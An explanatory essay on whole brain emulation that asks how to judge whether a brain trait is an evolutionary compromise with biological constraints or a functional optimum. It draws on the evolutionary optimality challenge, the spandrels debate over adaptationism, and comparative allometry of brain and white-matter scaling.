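# How to tell whether a brain trait is a compromise with biological constraints or a functional optimum

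## What makes a brain trait a compromise, and why would an emulation project ask?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for modelling one particular brain on a computer, in enough detail to reproduce that brain's behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, describe scanning the brain's structure, building a software model from the scan and running the model on suitable hardware. They distinguish this from simulation, which need only match the outward results, whereas an emulation must also reproduce the internal causes at some chosen level of detail. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent a plausible answer.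 An emulation would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, that is probably a few decades away.

An emulation would have many numbers that its operator could change, called emulation parameters, such as how readily a neuron's membrane passes current (its conductance), how long a signal takes to travel, and how many neurons a region has. These are difficult or impossible to change in living tissue, but the operator could edit them in software. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* gives the example of adding neurons to one area of the cortex, or turning their excitability up or down, to see what happens. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, imagine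 an operator who replaces all the neurons of one cell type with a variant from a library, one brain region at a time. The operator could do all this without knowing why any parameter has its value. Sandberg and Bostrom call knowing how a piece of cortex is organised "logically separate" from knowing why it is organised that way, and they expect that a project could build an emulation without knowing why.

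The reason a brain trait exists matters once someone wants to change that trait in an emulation. A human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and 60% in a newborn. It also has to fit inside a skull that once had to fit through a birth canal. Some of the brain's traits may exist only because of constraints like these. An emulation doesn't need food or have to be born, so an emulation project would ask whether it could drop those traits without harm.

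### The evolutionary optimality challenge

Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) proposed a test for changes of this sort in *The Wisdom of Nature*. They were considering drugs and genetic interventions for living people, but the reasoning also applies to emulations with little change. Anyone who wants to improve a trait should first ask, if the change is such a good one, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" They named this the evolutionary optimality challenge, and Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) revised it in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*.

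Natural selection has produced organs more complex than anything engineers can build, and people who tinker with those organs often do damage, so an improvement that seems to have no drawback probably has one that nobody has noticed. To meet the challenge, the proposer must explain why selection would have missed the change, or worked against it, even though it would be good for us now. Bostrom and colleagues group the acceptable explanations under altered tradeoffs, evolutionary incapacity and value discordance.

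Altered tradeoffs matter most to an emulation project, because moving a brain from tissue to a computer would change its resources and demands far more than the move from savannah to office did. Human brains evolved in hunter-gatherers who were often short of food, and a balance that suited them may not suit people with different resources or demands. Food is now plentiful and surgeons can deliver babies by caesarean section, so Bostrom and colleagues think somewhat more brain growth before birth might pass the test. Constant alertness to the surroundings helped people avoid predators, but it now makes it harder to concentrate on a spreadsheet.

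Evolutionary incapacity covers traits that would have helped our ancestors but did not arise or did not spread. Sometimes the cause is *fundamental inability*. No organism grows a titanium skeleton or a silicon chip, for example. Bostrom and colleagues add that this explanation works only if evolution could not have produced the same benefit in any other way. If neurons could have done the chip's job by other means, we still need to explain why they don't.

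Sometimes the cause is a *local optimum*, a position from which every small change lowers fitness although a large one would raise it. Their example is the appendix. Losing it altogether might have raised fitness, but a smaller appendix becomes inflamed more often, so selection could not remove it gradually. Sometimes the cause is *lag*. By their figures, a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% needs 9,200 generations to go from 0.01% of a population to half of it. At 25 years a generation, that is 230,000 years, and the environment may well change in that time.

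Value discordance means that selection favoured one thing and we want another. Contraception is a clear example, because we want to control our fertility but selection would not have favoured a voluntary off-switch for it. Bostrom and colleagues want anyone who proposes a change on these grounds to identify what about it would have lowered fitness and to be willing to accept that effect. They mention the "Doogie" mice, which genetic engineers gave better memories but which also turned out to be more sensitive to pain.

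Sleep saves energy and food is now cheap, but Bostrom and colleagues don't conclude from this that people could profitably sleep less with the help of caffeine or modafinil, a drug that promotes wakefulness. Sleep has other functions, which researchers understand poorly. If those functions explain why people sleep as long as they do, cheap food is no reason to sleep less. Bostrom and Sandberg had also warned that a drug may affect the body in ways unrelated to the tradeoff its user wants to adjust. An emulation's operator could avoid much of that problem by editing a single parameter, but an emulated brain with no energy to save may still need whatever else sleep does for it.

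### A compromise in numbers

A *constraint* is anything that keeps a trait from the value that would serve its function best, such as a physical limit, a drawback, a link between parts that grow together, or an inherited starting point. A *compromise* is a trait value that would have been different without some constraint. A *functional optimum* is the trait value that performs a stated function best, whatever its drawbacks.

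Costs are the easiest constraint to write down. Let x be the value of a trait, say the number of neurons devoted to some task, with B(x) the benefit and C(x) the cost. The constrained optimum is the x that makes

B(x) − λC(x)

as large as possible. Here λ is a price. It converts units of cost into units of benefit, and it is high when food is scarce.

Suppose a trait of size x has benefit B(x) = log(1 + x), using the natural logarithm, so that each increase in x adds less benefit than the last. Suppose also that the trait uses x units of a resource, and each unit reduces the net benefit by λ. Increasing x is worthwhile as long as the marginal benefit, 1/(1 + x), exceeds λ, so the best value is x = 1/λ − 1. This is 9 when λ = 0.1 and 99 when λ = 0.01. A tenfold fall in λ therefore makes the trait eleven times larger but only doubles the benefit, from log 10 to log 100.

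At λ = 0 the formula gives no answer, because the logarithm rises forever and no value is best. Some other constraint has to determine the trait's value. A trait like this has no functional optimum, so no one could remove the constraint that λ represents and set the trait to its ideal value.

Other benefits do have a peak. A neuron's excitability might, since a cell that fires at everything is about as uninformative as one that never fires. Suppose the benefit is B(x) = 10x − x²/2, which is highest at x = 10, and the cost is the same as before. The best x is now 10 − λ, which is 9 at λ = 1, the same value as in the logarithmic case at λ = 0.1. Both traits are compromises, and both measure 9. If their costs were removed, however, excitability would rise to 10 and stop, while the number of neurons would grow without limit. A researcher who has measured only the 9 cannot tell these situations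 apart without knowing something about the benefit curve or λ.

Some constraints, such as a developmental link or an inherited starting point, limit which values of x arise for selection to act on, rather than adding a fitness penalty to x. The best available value may therefore be much worse than the best possible one.

### What a computer removes, keeps and adds

An emulation is not constrained by the body's energy budget, the volume of the skull or the width of the birth canal. Linssen and Koene give the blood's limited oxygen supply as another feature of real brains that a modeller might prefer not to copy.

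Some constraints remain in an emulation because they don't come from biological tissue. A camera in dim light catches few photons, just as an eye does. An emulated person still encounters a limited number of examples of anything, and a learner with more adjustable connections can more easily fit the accidental features of those examples along with the pattern. A brain trait that helps with noisy inputs or limited data should be about as useful in software as in a biological brain. The inherited starting point also remains a constraint, because an emulation begins as a copy of a grown brain.

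Computing also brings tradeoffs, which Linssen and Koene argue will persist for as long as computation uses any resources. A simulation advances in discrete timesteps. Halving the timestep typically doubles the computation, but too long a timestep can make the model neurons fire in artificial synchrony. Storing each synapse with fewer bits saves memory but may reduce accuracy, and there are so many synapses that even a small saving on each one matters. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with fairly simple model neurons would take about 0.1 petaFLOP/s (10¹⁴ arithmetic operations a second) and 1–2 terabytes of memory. One high-end graphics processor of 2025 could do the arithmetic but held only 288 gigabytes, so the model would need four to seven of them. For mammalian brains, they name memory and the links between processors as the main hardware bottlenecks, ahead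 of processing power.

So emulation replaces metabolic constraints with computing constraints, which affect different traits. In tissue, spikes use energy, and a mostly silent neuron uses little. A simulator that updates every neuron at every timestep spends computation on the silent ones too. Extra neurons still need a lot of resources, but in memory instead of glucose. In the logarithmic example, replacing a metabolic penalty of 0.1 with a computing penalty of 0.02 should move the trait from 9 to 49.

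### Origin and present dependence

The operator also needs to know how much a brain's current functioning relies on a trait, regardless of why the trait evolved. Even a correct evolutionary account leaves out this *present dependence*.

Suppose a signal takes ten milliseconds to cross part of the brain only because faster nerve fibres would be thicker and take up too much room. The delay originated purely as a compromise with space, but over a lifetime the neurons that receive the signal may have adjusted their connections to its timing. If they have, an operator who sets the delay to zero in an emulation will scramble the signal. Conversely, the cough reflex presumably does its job very well, but an emulation without lungs might not need it.

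Adding one more term to the formula shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the benefit also falls when x is out of step with another trait y, so that it equals log(1 + x) − 0.01(x − y)². With a penalty of 0.1 per unit of x, selection brings both traits to 9. If the penalty were removed and both traits could rise together, the gain would have no limit. An operator who edits x alone and leaves y at 9 does best at about x = 12.7, for a gain of roughly 0.2. An operator who is right about the origin of the trait could still set x to 99, which would add 2.3 in direct benefit and lose 81 to the mismatch.

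Bostrom and colleagues say that a good answer to their challenge does not guarantee success, because there may be more than one sufficient reason why selection did not produce the change. They offer the heuristic as a complement to clinical trials and to a mechanistic understanding of the organ, and add that a complete mechanistic understanding would make it unnecessary. By Sandberg and Bostrom's account, an emulation need not supply that understanding, because a model can contain every component and every local rule without anyone understanding what these do together.

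Biologists investigate a trait's origin by comparing species, calculating optimal trait values, studying how individuals differ, and testing whether the trait is a by-product of something else. These methods help explain why a trait has the value it has, but whether it is safe to change depends on how the brain uses it now. The origin is still some evidence about that, though it is better evidence of danger than of safety. Finding that a trait does more than save energy, as sleep does, gives reason to expect trouble from removing it. Finding that it arose only to save energy removes one reason for worry, but other brain functions may have come to rely on it since.

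It also matters whether the account of a trait's origin is right. Powell and Buchanan objected in 2011 that the heuristic assumes evolution is a better optimiser than it is. Bostrom and colleagues reply that overrating evolution would only make the heuristic too cautious, because it would raise more false alarms and any change that still passed would be all the safer. That seems right when the person using the heuristic is hard to satisfy, but it is less reassuring when they see a tradeoff behind every trait. "This exists to save energy" is itself an explanation by natural selection, and if it is mistaken, it leads them to approve a change they should have rejected.

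## What did the spandrels critique object to, and what survives of it?

In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, Gould and Lewontin (1979) objected that biologists accepted explanations based on natural selection because they were plausible, without testing them against others. Such explanations are easy to produce for almost any trait, because a biologist can say that selection perfected the trait or, if it works badly, that the drawbacks of perfecting it would have outweighed the benefits. Gould and Lewontin called this habit the adaptationist programme. Adaptationism is the view that natural selection is the main or only explanation most traits need, or at least the best one to look for first. "Panglossian" refers to Dr Pangloss in Voltaire's *Candide*, who believes that everything is for the best and that we have noses so that we can wear spectacles.

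### How an adaptive story survives failure

According to Gould and Lewontin, adaptationists divide an organism into traits and explain each one as the best design for some function. The division itself may be a mistake. They regard the chin, for example, as the product of two growth fields interacting in the jaw, not as a separate part of the body. Anyone who asks what the chin is for has assumed that selection shaped it as a unit.

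Gould and Lewontin accept that improving one part of an animal can make another worse. They object to treating such trade-offs as the only limit on perfection, because adaptationists can then explain any clear defect as part of the best compromise for the whole animal, so that selection accounts for the bad parts as well as the good ones.

This complicates the search for compromises in the brain. A researcher who shows that energy costs hold a trait below its functional optimum has still given an adaptive explanation, because selection balances a benefit against a cost in the formula B(x) − λC(x). The formula leaves out the possibility that the trait has its value by accident or because it grows along with something else.

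When an adaptive story fails, another adaptive story usually replaces it. Gould and Lewontin illustrate this with mountain bluebirds. The biologist Barash put a stuffed male near two nests while the resident males were away, once before the females had laid their eggs and twice afterwards, at ten-day intervals. The first time, the returning males attacked the model and, to a lesser extent, their mates. By the third time, they had almost stopped attacking their mates. Barash concluded that males guard against infidelity while they can still lose paternity. But the males might have recognised the model. Barash could have tested this by showing it to a male for the first time after the eggs were laid, but he did not do so.

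Another team repeated the experiment with eastern bluebirds and saw no males attack their mates at any stage. They suggested that replacement females might be scarcer in this species, so males had to treat their mates better, in which case both sets of results would fit evolutionary theory. Gould and Lewontin asked what use a theory is if no careful study can contradict it.

Gould and Lewontin also separate a trait's current use from the reason it exists. *Tyrannosaurus* may have used its tiny front legs to help itself up from the ground. But its ancestors had longer front legs, which may well have shrunk as a side effect of growth changes that enlarged the head and hind limbs. So whether an animal now depends on a trait is poor evidence of how the trait originated, and the reverse is also true.

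### The San Marco spandrels and the alternatives to adaptation

In St Mark's in Venice, a dome rests on rounded arches. Where two arches meet at right angles, they leave a tapering triangular space, which Gould and Lewontin call a spandrel. They point out that any dome on rounded arches produces these spaces. The artists at St Mark's filled the four spandrels with mosaics of the evangelists, which fit so well that the spaces look as if they were made for them. In biology, a spandrel is a trait that arose as a by-product of other traits, without selection favouring it for its own sake. Cortical columns, the vertical groups of cells in the cortex, may be an example.

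The architectural example is less clear-cut than the analogy needs. The spaces at San Marco are properly called pendentives, as Why Evolution Is True's *its a spandrel sort of* (2009) acknowledges. Daniel Dennett developed this point in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). Builders can fill the corners under a dome in several ways, so he argued that the smooth surfaces at San Marco were chosen to hold the mosaics. If he is right, something had to fill the corners, but it didn't have to be that shape. Brains raise the same problem. Long-distance connections have to take up some room, for instance, but it doesn't follow that their actual arrangement is a by-product. Anyone who calls a trait a by-product should say which feature of it was unavoidable and why.

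Gould and Lewontin list five alternatives to direct adaptation, one of which is the use of an existing spandrel. They say that if blushing turned out to help people attract mates, that would not explain why blood is red.

Another is chance, because in a finite population gene variants can spread or disappear through random sampling, called genetic drift, even when selection favors the opposite outcome. A new mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a probability of only about 2s of becoming established, so Bostrom and colleagues' mutation with a 0.1% advantage has about one chance in 500. Harmful variants also commonly spread through the whole population when their disadvantage is no larger than about one divided by the population size. If many genes influence a trait, selection on each may be that weak, and the population can end up with slightly worse versions of many of them.

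A trait can also change because growth ties it to another trait that selection favours. Gould and Lewontin's example is brain size. Allometry, the way one part changes with the size of another, is usually written as a power law. Across species, they put the exponent for brain against body at 0.66, so a doubled body goes with a brain about 58% larger. Among adults of a single species, the exponent is only 0.2 to 0.4. Russell Lande had calculated from breeding experiments on mice that selecting for body size alone gives an exponent of 0.35, or a brain about 27% larger for a doubled body. So we probably don't need the advantages of a larger brain to explain the differences within a species, although Gould had once offered such an explanation.

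Gould and Lewontin say that the 0.66 exponent relating brain size to body size must reflect good design because it recurs in so many groups of animals, though they admit that nobody knows what the design is for. This looks rather like the reasoning they criticise elsewhere in "The Spandrels of San Marco", since a growth rule shared by all vertebrates might recur just as widely.

Selection and adaptation can also occur without each other. A mutation that doubles the number of eggs an animal lays will spread even if the food supply lets no more young survive, leaving the population no better adapted than before. Conversely, many sponges and corals have shapes that suit the local current because the current influenced how they grew. A brain connection could similarly be well tuned because experience adjusted it during a person's life. Selection would then explain why the connection can adjust,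 but not why it has its present strength.

The last alternative is that several solutions work equally well and history determines which one a population has. *Cerion* land snails on windy West Indian coasts almost always have white, thick, squat shells. There are two ways of growing a white shell, two of thickening it and three of making it squat, and Bahamian populations include all 12 combinations. Gould and Lewontin doubt that anyone will find a design reason why different islands have different combinations.

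By-product explanations need evidence too, and the paper gives a good example. V-shaped patterns recur throughout the molluscs, in the ribs, colours and mineral structure of their shells. The palaeontologist Adolf Seilacher argued that most of them have no function. Some of the coloured clams live buried in sediment, where nothing can see them. The patterns also vary a lot between individuals where they seem to have no function, and much less where they do, as in one species whose chevrons work as mimicry. So someone who thinks a particular pattern is useful can check whether it varies little between individuals.

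### The replies

Mayr (1983), in *How to Carry Out the Adaptationist Program?*, agreed that dividing an organism into smaller and smaller traits leads to absurd explanations, but he considered this a misuse of the programme. Asking what an organ is for had been very productive. William Harvey, for example, discovered the circulation of the blood partly by asking why veins have valves. Mayr also saw nothing wrong with replacing one failed adaptive story with another, because science normally works this way. Researchers who wanted to know how birds navigate investigated the sun, the stars, magnetism and smell in turn.

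But the bird example is easier than the general case, because birds do find their way home. Some mechanism must therefore exist, and ruling one out makes the others more likely. A trait may have no function, so ruling out one function should also make it more likely that the trait is a by-product. Mayr wanted biologists to exhaust the selective explanations before settling for chance, because they can show that selection would favour a trait but can probably never prove that chance produced it. Under this rule, an imaginative biologist can keep proposing new selective explanations and never have to accept chance.

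Mayr added that Gould and Lewontin's alternatives all involve selection somewhere and are therefore legitimate forms of the adaptationist programme. Novick's *One Kind of Adaptationism* calls this reply both "entirely sensible" and "quite outrageous". If the question is how selection produces adaptations, Mayr is right that correlated growth is part of the answer. But Gould and Lewontin were interested in correlated growth itself, and knowing that selection acted on one part of an animal does not explain why another part grows with it.

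Queller (1995), in *The Spaniels of St. Marx and the Panglossian Paradox*, parodied the spandrels paper's rhetoric. He granted that its charge of "storytelling" had some truth behind it, but argued that the word is a rude name for proposing hypotheses. Biologists of the 1970s had new tools for explaining social behaviour and proposed hypotheses faster than they could test them. Those hypotheses were testable, though, and he thought many had since held up.

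Queller also cited Winsor's chapter on how other scientists had used the paper, from a book about its rhetoric. Many papers citing Gould and Lewontin mention the nonadaptive alternatives, explain why they don't fit, and settle on an adaptive explanation. Queller took this as a sign that the alternatives had not been very fruitful. It could equally be a sign that the critique worked, since Gould and Lewontin had asked people to consider rival explanations. An adaptive explanation is better supported when a rival has been considered and rejected.

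Other replies defended optimality models, which calculate the best value of a trait given a function, a set of alternatives and a set of constraints. According to *Three Kinds of Adaptationism* (Godfrey-Smith, 2001), John Maynard Smith, who did much to establish these models, denied that they are useful only if nature really optimises, but accepted that they would be useless if organisms were not well adapted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* attributes to Parker and Maynard Smith (1990) the bolder argument that genetic constraints may keep a population from the optimum, but new mutations remove those constraints over evolutionary time. This requires the right mutations to occur and the environment to stay stable long enough for them to spread. That is a lot to assume about humans, because small advantages spread slowly and our way of life has changed so much.

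### Which adaptationism an inference about a neuron needs

Godfrey-Smith thinks that people in this debate often argue about different claims because "adaptationism" covers three separate views. Empirical adaptationism holds that selection is so powerful, and useful variation so plentiful, that selection alone predicts most of what evolves. Explanatory adaptationism holds that apparent design is the big question in biology and that selection is the answer. Someone could accept this while believing that selection accounts for only 1% of genetic change. Methodological adaptationism is advice to look for adaptations first. None of these views implies another. Gould and Lewontin attacked the empirical and methodological versions.

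Suppose a researcher calculates which thickness of nerve fibre best balances speed and space, finds that real fibres are about that thick, and concludes that their thickness is a compromise with space. Methodological adaptationism is enough to justify the calculation. Even a poor match would have been informative, as a hint that something other than selection had influenced the thickness.

Inferring the conclusion from a good match also requires some empirical adaptationism, at least about nerve fibres. Selection on their thickness must have been strong enough, and fibres of other thicknesses must have arisen often enough, for the population to reach the best value. Otherwise the match may be a coincidence. Explanatory adaptationism does not support the inference, because considering design important does not make any particular fibre well designed. The evolutionary optimality challenge needs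 the same empirical assumption. If selection rarely produced improvements, the absence of a change would be no reason to suspect that the change has a hidden drawback.

The assumption doesn't have to hold for all of biology. Godfrey-Smith allows versions restricted to one class of traits, and Maynard Smith defended his methods for structures and behaviours of a kind that drift was unlikely to explain. The assumption is probably safer for some emulation parameters than for others. The number of neurons in a large region affects how much energy the whole animal needs, so selection on it has probably been strong. The density of one ion channel in one cell type is closer to the molecular level, where drift is a much more serious rival explanation. Godfrey-Smith warns against picking traits that suit adaptive explanation and then treating success with those as evidence about traits in general.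 An optimality model's success in predicting neuron numbers would therefore be weak evidence about ion channels.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, when an optimality model fails, an empirical adaptationist rejects it and builds another, whereas a methodological adaptationist can conclude that selection had little influence on the trait. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober proposed settling the empirical question trait by trait, by comparing models that include only selection with models that also include other factors.

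Novick doubts that the three views are as separate as they sound. A model that includes only selection may explain why a trait has its present value rather than another available one. It cannot explain why the trait lacks a value that development never produced, because the model leaves such values out. Anyone who says without qualification that the model explains the trait has decided that only the available values matter, and Novick thinks this is explanatory adaptationism again. For an emulation project, this gap in the explanation matters more than the label, because an operator can give a parameter a value that no animal has ever had. Evidence that the brain has the best value that development could produce does not show whether the new value would be better.

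### Two meanings of "constraint"

In *Two Concepts of Constraint* (1994), Amundson argued that evolutionary and developmental biologists were using the word "constraint" differently. A constraint on adaptation keeps a population from becoming fitter. For example, a population can be stuck at a local optimum because it would have to become less fit before it could become fitter. A constraint on form limits what development can produce, whether or not any of the forms it rules out would be fitter.

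Novick quotes an example from the philosopher Tim Lewens. An animal that runs on its hind legs would do best with long hind legs and short forelegs, but its development makes all four legs long or all four short. This constrains form, and it also constrains adaptation because it rules out the best body for running. The animal can't have short hind legs and long forelegs either, but that doesn't put it at a disadvantage. Someone who studies only adaptation would never notice that this second combination is missing, whereas a developmental biologist would expect both combinations to be missing for the same reason.

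A constraint on form makes a trait a compromise only if it excluded a better version of that trait. But what counts as better depends on the job. Long forelegs might suit a climber, and a brain that would have been useless to a hunter-gatherer might suit an emulation with different work and different resources. So a limit that did not disadvantage our ancestors may still have excluded something an emulation's operator would want.

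Biologists also disagree about whether a constraint competes with an adaptive explanation. Gould and Lewontin treat constraints as rivals to selection, while people who build optimality models treat them as background, because every such model has to start from some list of what is possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia connects the dispute to a philosophical one about whether a mere limit can cause anything, but in practice whether the two compete seems to depend on what the constraint hypothesis claims. A maximum thickness for nerve fibres can be part of an adaptive model of the best thickness, so it doesn't compete with that model. Donald Symons, however, proposed that the female orgasm exists because the tissue responsible forms in both sexes early in development and selection for the male orgasm is strong. His account is a real rival to the adaptive ones because they require selection to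 have favoured the trait in women and his does not.

Amundson, in *Why are developmental constraints “constraints”?*, adds that development enables evolutionary change as much as it limits it. This matters for editing a brain in software, because a growing brain that makes extra neurons can also grow their connections, but an operator who adds neurons to an emulation has to supply the connections too.

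### Testing a claim about a brain trait

Francis Galton once told the philosopher Herbert Spencer that nobody knew why fingertips have ridges. Spencer said to start from their purpose, which he thought was obviously to protect the openings of the sweat glands, and built an elaborate theory on this. Galton replied that the argument was beautiful, but that the openings run along the tops of the ridges, not in the valleys between them. Gould and Lewontin use the story to criticize Spencer, but his theory was at least specific enough for Galton to check.

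A researcher might claim that a ten-millisecond delay between two brain regions exists only because faster fibres would take up too much room. They should first give a reason for treating this delay as one trait. The delay depends on the length, thickness and insulation of the fibres, and if a single growth process sets fibre thickness throughout the brain, selection may never have acted on this pathway separately. Rival explanations for the delay include that growth process and a need for the signal to reach the receiving neurons late.

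Some possible result must also count against the claim. If fibre thickness is a compromise between speed and space, fibres should be thicker where speed matters more. If they were no thicker in those pathways than in others, the growth explanation would look better than the compromise. If faster fibres would fit easily but make the brain work worse, the delay probably has a function of its own.

The claim that a trait is only a constraint can be as untested as the claim that it is an adaptation. Mayr complained that biologists tired of bad adaptive stories often gave up on explanation and simply called a trait the best possible compromise, part of the body plan or an incidental by-product. Someone who calls the delay a by-product should be able to say what it is a by-product of, and how it would change if that other thing changed. The mouse experiments meet this standard for brain size, because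 breeders could select for body size alone and measure how much brain size changed with it.

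## What can comparing brains across species show?

Brain size varies much more across living mammals than it did in the breeding experiments on mice. Puxeddu, Faskowitz and colleagues (2024), in *Relation of connectome topology to brain volume across 103 mammalian species*, analysed brains with volumes from 0.08 to almost 1,600 cubic centimetres, a roughly 19,000-fold range. Biologists can compare species to find out which parts of the brain have grown or shrunk together and which animals depart from the usual pattern, but it is harder to find out whether energy, space, growth or function explains that pattern.

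### The allometric equation

The power law for allometry is

y = ax^b

where x might be the volume of the whole brain, y the volume of one part, and a and b are constants. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log y = log a + b log x

which is the equation of a straight line. So if both axes are logarithmic, species that follow the rule lie along a line.

The slope of the line is the exponent b. Imam, Kielo and colleagues (2026), in *Dual computational systems in the development and evolution of mammalian brains*, compared several brain parts with a "core" consisting of the medulla, midbrain, diencephalon and striatum, in 182 mammal species. The slope was 1.40 for the neocortex, the layered sheet that covers most of a human brain. It was 0.83 for the hippocampus, which is important for memory and navigation, and 0.66 for the olfactory system, which handles smell. A species with ten times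 as much core therefore has, on average, about 25 times as much neocortex, seven times as much hippocampus and not quite five times as much olfactory system. If b were 1, the part and the core would stay in proportion. (For an area compared with a volume, the proportional slope is 2/3, because doubling an object's length multiplies its area by four and its volume by eight.)

The intercept, log a, sets the height of the line. It depends on the units, so it means little for a single group, but it is useful for comparing two groups with the same slope. If one group's line is 0.7 higher on a base-10 log scale, its members have about five times as much of the part at every size.

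The residual is a species' distance above or below the line. Because the axes are logarithmic, it represents the ratio of actual to predicted size. The nine-banded armadillo has a neocortex 2.8 times smaller than the line predicts for its core, and a hippocampus twice as large as predicted.

A residual depends on what the researcher compares the part with. If an animal's core had shrunk, every other part would look large by comparison. The residual also depends on which species and statistical method the researcher uses to fit the line. Heuer (2019) describes a dispute over whether the human prefrontal cortex is larger than expected for a primate. Some analyses found it exceptionally large, while others found it about as large as expected. Researchers could apply their different methods to the same published data, but this had not settled the question.

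### Related species and phylogenetic regression

Suppose a plot of ten mouse species and ten monkey species shows that animals with larger brains have proportionally more neocortex. This pattern may come from a single event. If the monkeys' ancestor happened to acquire both a large brain and a large neocortex, all ten monkey species could have inherited them. Ordinary regression would treat the twenty species as independent pieces of evidence and make the result look much more certain than it is.

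Phylogenetic regression uses an evolutionary tree to correct for this. It still fits a line, but it expects close relatives to depart from the line in similar ways. In the simplest version, traits drift at random along the branches of the tree, so the covariance between two species' residuals is proportional to the time their ancestors spent as one lineage. If V is the matrix of those shared times, X contains the predictors and y the trait values, the estimated coefficients are

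β = (XᵀV⁻¹X)⁻¹XᵀV⁻¹y

Multiplying by V⁻¹ gives less weight to species that add little to the evidence from their relatives. For example, if ten species have residuals with a correlation of 0.9 between every pair, their average is about as informative as 1.1 independent species (10/(1 + 9 × 0.9)).

Real traits don't always follow the tree this closely, so researchers often estimate Pagel's λ, which multiplies the shared times. At λ = 1, the residuals follow the tree as random drift would predict. At λ = 0, the residuals of close relatives are no more alike than those of distant ones, and the method gives the same line as ordinary regression. *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity* reports that across 14 primate species, the surface area of the cortex rises with the volume of the cerebrum with an exponent of 0.85, well above the proportional value of 2/3, and that λ is 0. Ancestry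 made no detectable difference to that line, although 14 species are not many for estimating λ.

An older method, independent contrasts, subtracts the values of sister branches from each other, so that each data point represents a separate stretch of evolution. Neither method can make one evolutionary change count as several independent ones. If the neocortex expanded once at the origin of the primates, comparing all living primates with all living rodents still gives us only one expansion to explain.

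### When the line is a curve

A plot that looks straight on logarithmic axes is weak evidence of an exact power law. For example, x + x^1.23 is not a power of x, but its slope on those axes changes so gradually that the plot could easily look straight.

The relationship between brain and body size seems to have misled people in this way. Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary Dynamics of Mammalian Brain and Body Size*, compared about 1,500 mammal species, allowing for their ancestry, and found that the relationship is curved even on logarithmic axes. Brain mass rises with body mass throughout, but less and less steeply. We can write this as

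log y = log a + b log x + c(log x)²

with a negative c, so the slope at any point is b + 2c log x. With made-up values of b = 0.8 and c = −0.02, and body mass in grams, the slope is 0.76 for a ten-gram animal and 0.56 for one that weighs a tonne.

Groups of animals with different body sizes would then have different slopes even if they all followed the same curve. Venditti and colleagues think the curve accounts for these differences in slope, for which biologists had proposed various other explanations. The curve also affects the residuals, because a straight line fitted to curved data is too high at both ends. Very large mammals therefore look small-brained for their bodies even if they lie exactly on the curve, and biologists who look for the reason may be trying to explain an artefact.

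This weakens Gould and Lewontin's argument that the 0.66 exponent must reflect good design. If the relationship between brain and body size is curved, 0.66 is roughly an average over some range of body sizes and has no special importance.

### White matter and the cost of wire

White matter is the best-known case in which allometry seems to show a physical constraint. The cortex's outer layer is grey matter, which contains neurons' cell bodies and local connections. Beneath it is white matter, which contains the long fibres that connect distant areas. Zhang and Sejnowski (2000), in *A universal scaling law between gray matter and white matter*, compared the two in 59 species and found that white matter increases as grey matter to the power 1.23 ± 0.01, so a cortex with ten times as much grey matter has about seventeen times as much white matter.

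Zhang and Sejnowski explain the exponent with two assumptions. The first is that each square millimetre of cortex sends the same total cross-section of long fibres into the white matter, whatever the size of the brain. The second is that the layout of the cortex keeps those fibres as short as possible, so their average length grows only as fast as the width of the brain.

Let G be the volume of grey matter, T its thickness, A its surface area and L the average length of the long fibres. The volume of white matter, W, is proportional to the total cross-section of the fibres multiplied by their length:

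W ∝ A × L

Thickness T increases only slightly with size, roughly as G^0.1, so the area A = G/T is proportional to G^0.9. The width of the brain increases roughly as the cube root of its volume, so L is proportional to G^(1/3). The exponents add up to 0.9 + 0.33 = 1.23, as observed. With ten times as much grey matter, the fibres' total cross-section is about 7.9 times larger and their average length is about 2.2 times greater. Multiplying these gives the factor of seventeen.

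In an emulation, a long connection takes up no more memory than a short one. An operator who enlarged a cortex tenfold by the same rule would need to store about eight times as many long-range connections, without the extra factor of two for length. Even eight may be too many, because larger brains also have some thicker, faster fibres, which account for part of the cross-section. The operator would still have to give each connection a delay, but could set it without thickening the fibre. Distance would matter again between neurons on different processors, but it would depend on how the software had distributed them, which the operator could change.

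Wire takes up space within the grey matter too. Stevens (1999), in *Wiring Optimization in the Brain*, reports that a cubic millimetre of cortex contains about 100,000 neurons, a billion synapses and four kilometres of axon, the fibres that carry neurons' output. Axons and dendrites, the branches that receive signals, fill about 60% of the volume. Stevens calculated that this is also the proportion that allows the most synapses per neuron. If the calculation is right, an emulated neuron could have more synapses if its wire took up no space, though the extra synapses might not be useful.

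### Is there one law for white matter?

Later measurements give somewhat lower exponents. *Frontal White Matter Volume Is Associated with Brain Enlargement* reports a slope of 1.18 (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 1.30) from a phylogenetic regression on 18 primates. At that slope, ten times as much grey matter would go with about 15 times as much white matter, though the interval allows 12 to 20 times. Puxeddu and colleagues measured whole-brain white and grey matter in 201 animals and found a slope of 1.16, or a factor of about 14. They recalculated this slope 10,000 times, using 90% of the animals each time, and it varied by only about 0.01. This probably understates the uncertainty, since any two samples share most of their animals. Their discussion gives the exponent as 4/3, but that would mean a factor of almost 22.

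A larger difficulty is that different groups of mammals may follow different scaling rules. In *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification*, a rodent and a primate with the same amount of grey matter have different amounts of white matter. Cortical thickness also scales differently. According to *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla*, it increases as surface area to the power 0.17 in primates, 0.35 in rodents and 0.47 in artiodactyls, the group that includes pigs and antelopes. Putting these values into Zhang and Sejnowski's derivation gives white-matter exponents of about 1.19, 1.07 and 1.02. So even if their wiring argument is right, it doesn't lead to one exponent for all mammals.

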